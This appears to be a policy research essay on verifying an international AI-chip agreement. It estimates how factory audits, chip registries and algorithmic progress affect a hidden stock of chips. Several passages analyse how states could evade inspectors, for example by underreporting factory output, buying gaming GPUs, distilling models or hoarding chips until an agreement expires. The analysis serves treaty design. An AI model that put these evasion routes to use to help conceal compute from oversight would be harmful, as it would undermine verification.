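Plan A would place auditors in the factories, and MIRI's draft treaty would also start its accounting of chips there. The industry is unusually well suited to this because so few companies make the key parts and equipment. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can use the process behind most current AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each processor.

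Counting memory would give auditors an independent check on how many chips a factory makes. A B200 needs eight stacks of memory, so a factory that receives 8 million stacks can't make more than a million B200s. If 80,000 stacks went missing, they would be enough for 10,000 chips, and inspectors could look for those chips even if the processor factory's records showed nothing wrong.

They would need this kind of check because a small error at a large factory can amount to many chips. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. If half of them work, making 10,000 chips a year takes only about 330 wafers, less than one a day. A factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month would need 0.14% of its output to make that many chips.

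Estimating production from the number of wafers therefore isn't accurate enough. If that factory made only AI chips and reported that 50% of its processors worked when the true figure was 51%, its records would omit about 144,000 working processors a year. Auditors would have to count the working processors after testing and again during packaging, when workers attach the memory. At that point an AI chip is also easy to tell from a phone chip made in the same plant.

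Knowing how many chips a factory makes isn't enough if nobody knows who is buying them. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through other companies. Analysts discovered this in 2024 when they took apart a Huawei processor and found TSMC silicon inside. The alleged total is about four times the number of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in two years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI counted finished chips, while the TSMC chips were bare processors and weaker than Nvidia's best.

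A treaty could go further and ban the production of new AI chips. Inspectors would then know that any newly made AI chip was illegal, without having to trace its owner. They would still have to visit chip factories to check that only other kinds of chips were being made, and the world would lose whatever useful work the new AI chips could have done. A less drastic treaty could let members buy chips fairly freely but require special permission for chipmaking machines. A country that left the treaty with only the chips it had bought would have an aging stock, while one that left with a factory could keep making more.

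### How hard a secret chip factory would be to build

A secret factory for advanced chips would be much harder to build than a secret data center. An advanced processor goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps over about three months, and each type of step needs its own equipment. Even a factory making one wafer a day would need nearly all of this equipment, along with very pure water and chemicals, a steady power supply and engineers with years of experience. An EUV machine is the size of a bus, costs well over $100 million and depends on ASML for spare parts. For almost any country except China, building such a factory in secret is close to impossible in the next decade.

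China has a big head start because it already has the companies, the engineers and many of the machines. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei on older lithography machines that don't use EUV. This is slower and wastes more silicon, but a government that wanted a few thousand chips for a secret programme wouldn't care much about the extra cost. ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China. By the end of 2025, Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of their own, but it hadn't yet produced working chips.

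Even so, a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would find it easier to underreport a declared factory's output than to build a secret factory. If China produced a million H100-equivalents a year and failed to report 1% of them, 10,000 would enter the untracked stock each year, enough to sustain a stock of 50,000 at a 20% annual loss rate. To rule this out, foreign auditors would need permanent access to China's factories, and they would have to detect a much smaller discrepancy than the one at Megaspeed.

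Domestic production also keeps most of the sales and factory records inside China. Imports of machines and memory still create records abroad, but there will be fewer of them as Chinese suppliers improve. The MATCH Act might slow that improvement by restricting which machines foreign companies can sell and repair. But CSIS notes that Beijing has used earlier controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip designers. Today's export controls could therefore reduce smuggling while increasing the amount of Chinese production that would need monitoring under a future treaty.

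### Whether consumer chips could fill the gap

Shops sell tens of millions of gaming graphics cards every year, and these can also run AI models. They don't meet a register's definition of an AI chip, so someone who couldn't replace broken H100s might buy them instead. Most are far too weak to be much use, but Nvidia's RTX 5090, which launched in 2025 for $2,000, can do about 40% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

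On that basis, 100,000 of these cards would provide 40,000 H100-equivalents and cost $200 million, a trivial sum for a large state. In practice they would provide much less. Each card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a model that just fits in eight B200s would need 48 cards. The cards also lack the fast direct links that let AI chips work together, so they would sit idle much of the time when training a large model. All 100,000 would draw about 58 megawatts before cooling, roughly twice as much as H100s with the same computing power on paper, which makes a big cluster easier to find.

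Consumer graphics cards are better suited to small experiments and to running trained models that fit on one or a few cards. A hidden research group could use them to keep working after its AI chips had broken, but they would be a poor replacement for a cluster that trains the most powerful models. They would be a better replacement if researchers found ways to train large models over slow connections.

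It is unclear whether the Chip Security Act would cover gaming cards. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* says the 2025 draft was broad enough to include the RTX 5090, while CSIS says it excluded consumer hardware. Monitoring high-bandwidth memory wouldn't help track gaming cards, because they use a different kind of memory.

A treaty could regulate large collections of gaming cards and ignore individual ones. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 40 RTX 5090s, more than almost any gamer owns. Inspectors would have trouble finding a collection just over that limit, but would have a good chance of noticing someone who bought 100,000 of the most expensive cards on the market.

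## How long hardware-based rules would hold

A single projection can combine all the ways the hidden stock loses and gains chips. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total in March 2026, and a first count misses 100,000 of them. The hidden share is then 0.5%.

Under *fast erosion*, holders lose 25% of their stock a year and add nothing. That is about 3% for wear plus what programmes with 1,000 insiders would lose through leaks at Grimes's highest rate. Under *slow erosion*, they lose 4% a year, to account for leaks at his lowest rate, 1% wear and an occasional leader who ends a programme. Under *erosion with inflow*, each year they lose 15% of their stock but gain 10,000 H100-equivalents, the number China could add by making a million and concealing 1% of them.

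| | Fast erosion | Slow erosion | Erosion with inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 5 years | 24,000 | 82,000 | 81,000 |
| Left after 10 years | 5,600 | 66,000 | 73,000 |
| Share after 10 years if the world total stays at 20 million | 0.03% | 0.33% | 0.37% |
| Share after 10 years if the world total grows to 200 million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.04% |

After five years, the totals for slow erosion and for erosion with inflow are almost the same, but the remedies differ. With slow erosion, every remaining chip dates from before the first count, so inspectors need better leads on old chips. With inflow, nearly half of the hidden compute after five years, and almost three-quarters after ten, was added after the first count, so auditors should examine the factories more closely.

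If the world total grows from 20 million chips to 200 million, a hidden stock of 100,000 falls from 0.5% of the total to 0.05%. But that growth makes the inspectors' job harder, because to rule out a hidden stock of that size they have to account for 99.95% of all chips instead of 99.5%.

### What moves the result most

The next table starts from the case with inflow and changes one input at a time.

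| Input | Starting value | Stock after 10 years if halved | Stock after 10 years if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first count | 100,000 | 63,000 | 93,000 |
| Added each year | 10,000 | 46,000 | 127,000 |
| Lost each year | 15% | 118,000 | 35,000 |

The loss rate matters most and is the least certain input, with estimates for leaks alone running from 0.4% to 22% a year. The first count matters little here, because most of the original chips are gone after ten years. If it misses twice as many chips, the stock at that point is only 27% larger. With slow erosion and no inflow, though, the final stock would be twice as large.

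Adding up the loss rates from leaks, buy-backs, audits and wear can be badly misleading, because wear removes a few chips at a time, while a leak can remove a whole programme's chips at once.

Suppose one state programme holds all 100,000 H100-equivalents and has a 15% chance of exposure each year. After ten years, there is an 80% chance that inspectors have found all the chips and a 20% chance that they have found none. The average number still hidden is about 20,000, but this is not a possible outcome. If 20 independent programmes held 5,000 each, with the same annual risk, about four would probably remain hidden, and the chance that at least half did would be under 1%.

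If a secret project needs 50,000 H100-equivalents to be dangerous, the same average loss rate leaves a 20% risk when the chips are either all lost or all kept, and almost none when they are lost steadily. For a large state programme, governments should therefore estimate the chance that it survives intact, and use a steady loss rate only for chips wearing out.

### When better algorithms outrun the losses

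None of this allows for better algorithms. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year and holders lose a fraction r of their chips, hidden effective compute changes each year by a factor of (1 − r)g. It falls only if

r > 1 − 1/g

If efficiency triples every year, holders would have to lose more than 67% of their chips annually for their effective compute to fall. Even fast erosion would reduce effective compute only if efficiency grew by less than 33% a year, and slow erosion only if it grew by less than 4%.

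Ten years of tripling would make algorithms 59,000 times as efficient. The 5,600 H100-equivalents left after fast erosion could then do as much as 330 million could at the start, more than 16 times the world's whole stock then. A hidden project almost certainly wouldn't gain that much, because an agreement would probably lower g and the project wouldn't benefit from every advance. But the stock would have to shrink by 67% a year to offset tripling, and even fast erosion shrinks it by only 25%. The case for a shrinking problem therefore depends more on g than on what happens to the chips.

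### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually estimate g by measuring how quickly compute requirements fall for training an AI to a given level of ability. The older standard estimate was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold and with a threefold estimate based on the falling prices of open models.

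Most of the newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability directly and gets a median of about tenfold, though it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with less compute than any before them. It gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averages the data. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that someone else has already reached, as a hidden project following published research would.

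Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews these studies and estimates tenfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold by modelling the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

| Source | Central estimate of g | Range | Yearly loss needed at the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | Not given | 71% |
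| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 | 2 to 400 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 90% |
| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 | 95% |

These ranges are very wide, partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. But even the low end, an annual doubling, would require holders to lose half their chips each year.

### Whether progress depends on large experiments

All these estimates come from years when AI companies were also adding compute very quickly. A hidden project with a fixed or shrinking stock of chips might not make the same gains.

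*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large models much more than small ones. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from companies using existing ideas at a larger scale.

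The evidence isn't strong, because the experiments were tiny and the conclusion about modern models requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that AI kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily.

Researchers may also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, since many look good on small models and fail on big ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes this need in its model. Using OpenAI's projections of slower spending growth, the paper forecasts that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper assumes that AI doesn't speed up AI research enough to make up for the missing compute, which is a big assumption now that AI does a growing share of that research.

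*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports the opposite view. It catalogued 36 innovations and found that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have discovered half of them. It concludes that limits on compute alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar view and cites DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model whose developers had limited hardware. But the first paper's count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and it is easier to say how little compute a discovery needed when you already know the idea worked.

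A freeze on compute would therefore probably lower g, though nobody can say by how much. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, partly because that is easier to enforce. But the tracked stock would then stop growing, so the hidden share would no longer shrink by itself.

### Plan A's reply

Plan A would have regulators slow algorithmic research while companies added chips, and would end the delay around 2040. It would also make research public, so hidden projects would learn from it. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author estimates that covert projects could use about 67% of new progress in algorithms and data if companies had to publish their training code. The figure falls to 47% if auditors release only redacted reports, and to 14% if auditors and researchers work in almost complete isolation. (The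 post labels these percentages as the share defended, but its totals make sense only if they are the share that leaks.)

A project that receives a fraction f of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, improves by a factor of g^f. The table shows how many chips holders would have to lose each year given this improvement, not counting any discoveries the hidden project makes itself.

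| What reaches the hidden project | Loss needed if algorithms improve threefold a year | Loss needed if they improve 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 33% |
| 67% (published research) | 52% | 24% |
| 47% (redacted reports) | 40% | 17% |
| 14% (near-total isolation) | 14% | 6% |

If research is still published, a rapid loss of untracked chips would just about offset algorithmic progress, if regulators can hold that progress to 1.5-fold a year. If the chips are lost slowly, hidden effective compute grows in every case. Plan A doesn't need hidden compute to fall, because tracked projects would be adding chips and should stay ahead. MIRI's plan doesn't have that protection.

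The hidden project would probably do better than the table suggests. One reader of Plan A asked what would stop it from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. The plan expects companies to accept "safety taxes", meaning they would use less efficient methods because these are easier to supervise. If the safer method needed three times as much compute, a hidden project that ignored the rule would get as much out of 500,000 chips as its lawful competitors got out of 1.5 million.

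Another reader worried that newly published techniques could make AI models that anyone can already download much more capable. A hidden project could then start from one of those models and save most of the cost of training.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. That estimate comes from a supporter of the plan, and it is a large risk for an agreement whose supporters expect to find nearly all the chips.

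### MIRI's reply

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would ban research that brings superintelligence closer. MIRI gives three reasons. Steady progress would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters. Sudden advances could leave them little warning. And a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods do.

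If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one H100 within three years, and to about half the computing power of a top gaming card within four.

Sudden algorithmic advances could be worse than gradual ones. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would offset almost seven years of shrinkage in the untracked stock at the fast rate, or 48 years at the slow rate.

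MIRI would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. It thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes several ways the ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes, even if nothing illegal was happening there. Once AI can do the research, tracking human researchers achieves much less.

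The ban also has to work extremely well, because MIRI wants the halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades. With slow erosion, hidden effective compute grows if a hidden project's algorithms improve by more than about 4% a year, which a secret team could probably manage without outside help. A ban would still make the halt last much longer than it would with threefold progress, but MIRI would need far better ways of finding chips to make it open-ended.

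### How many chips would matter

The number of chips a hidden project needs depends on what it wants to do.

| Purpose | H100-equivalents needed | Left after ten years of fast erosion (5,600)? | Left after ten years of slow erosion (66,000)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a frontier model that already exists | A few | Yes | Yes |
| Exceed MIRI's training limit within four months | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Train a frontier model with today's methods | 10,000 to 100,000 | No | Possibly |
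| Match the covert project in Plan A's scenario | 500,000 | No | No |

Running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one, according to Barnett's figures, and this gap is a serious problem for any regime based on chips. The files for a leading open model total about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a model that could do AI research by itself were stolen or published, someone with a handful of untracked chips could run it. No realistic rate of chip loss would shrink the untracked stock enough to prevent this, which is why Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains such a model.

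Training is a better target for chip rules, but better algorithms also reduce the number of chips it requires. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would need only about 3,700 three years from now. With fast erosion, 42,000 of the original 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would remain at that point.

A hidden project needs researchers and electricity as well as chips. Barnett thinks other governments might notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme. Electricity becomes less of an obstacle as the stock shrinks. A hundred thousand H100s use 70 megawatts before cooling, while 5,600 use about four, so the chips left after fast erosion would be much harder to find from their power use.

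Data may be the hardest to get. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including simulated tasks for AI systems to practise on. A hidden project couldn't hire thousands of outside experts to write such tasks without attracting attention. It might instead train its model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a smaller model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires a lot of output from the stronger model, so AI companies could help enforce a chip agreement by watching for customers who seem to be copying their models.

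### If the agreement fails first

An agreement can also end while most of the hidden chips still work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6.7% a year.

Under fast erosion, half of the hidden stock is gone in less than two and a half years, and the agreement has about an 85% chance of lasting that long. Under slow erosion, losing half takes 17 years, and the agreement will probably fail first, with only a 31% chance of lasting that long.

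The co-author who wrote the post considers breakdown a bigger danger than covert projects because it is much more likely, though its consequences would be slightly less bad on average. Breakdown would be dangerous partly because Plan A adds so much compute, which both sides could immediately use to race. The plan's exposed data centers, in Mongolia for American chips and in Canada for Chinese ones, are meant to prevent this, because the owner would destroy the chips rather than give them up. Each side would keep a smaller, agreed stock in "cold storage" to fall back on.

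If each side had a million H100-equivalents in cold storage and one side had hidden another 500,000, that side would start the new race with 50% more compute than its rival. The size of the cold-storage stocks should therefore depend on how many chips either side could plausibly be hiding.

One LessWrong critic objected that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, so the two presidents in the scenario threaten and shout at each other until one gives in. The critic also doubted that threats to destroy each other's chips would work as well as nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that missiles are in the air, while experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that the group had deliberately left the structure loose and would welcome a better design, and that the plan would still be better than today's race.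 That is a fair defence of the plan as a starting point, but it gives little reason to think the agreement would last, because governments will disagree often over ten years and any of those disputes could end it.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can't settle who ends up ahead. Access to research and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If an agreement preserved an American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. The balance could also shift after both sides had signed, giving the side losing ground a growing reason to leave.

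Finding hidden chips could also end the agreement. Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance each year of exposing a state programme, and the other side withdraws after half of these discoveries. That alone would create a 7.5% yearly risk of collapse, slightly more than the total risk implied by the 50% estimate. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on penalties short of withdrawal, and by treating chips that a country declares voluntarily much more leniently than chips that inspectors find.

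### What this means for the design of an agreement

Registration should start before a treaty looks likely. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance, and the AI Futures Project assumes in its estimate of what China could divert that diversion begins a year before the deal. The risk of waiting is also rising. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or more than 150,000 a week. Losing track of one week's shipments of those chips would leave a larger hidden stock than the one in the projection.

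Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent compute instead. This would keep chips in large data centers that inspectors can find. Small companies would lose some independence but could still use the chips.

Control of new production should come next, since it is easier to watch a few factories than to search for chips after they leave. Barnett recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later. Audits have to continue for as long as the agreement does, both to find old chips and to estimate the loss rate. If auditors record when each recovered chip went missing, they can tell whether the untracked chips are an old stock or more are still going missing.

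The length of the agreement should depend on how quickly hidden effective compute grows. Suppose a secret project becomes dangerous once its effective compute is ten times what 100,000 H100-equivalents could do at the start of the agreement. The table shows how long that would take if no new chips entered the untracked stock.

| Yearly improvement in the hidden project's algorithms | Slow erosion | Fast erosion |
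|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2 years | 3 years |
| 2-fold | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 20 years |
| 1.2-fold | 16 years | Never |

If the hidden project's algorithms improve threefold a year, halving the number of chips that the first count misses would delay the danger point by only about eight months under slow erosion. Slowing that progress to 1.5-fold a year would delay it by about four years. Plan A's delay lasts 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. For the danger point to be that far away, the algorithms could improve by no more than about 1.3-fold a year under slow erosion, or 1.6-fold under fast erosion.

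Nobody knows where the danger point is. Barnett thinks governments may recognise it only after they have passed it, and so advises them to act early and cautiously. If the end date is known in advance, a holder can also store chips and wait for it. Regular reviews, perhaps every two years, would be safer than a fixed end date. At each review, governments would update their estimates of the hidden stock and of algorithmic progress. If the time left in the table falls below the time they still need to make advanced AI safe, they would have to tighten the rules on research or find more of the chips.
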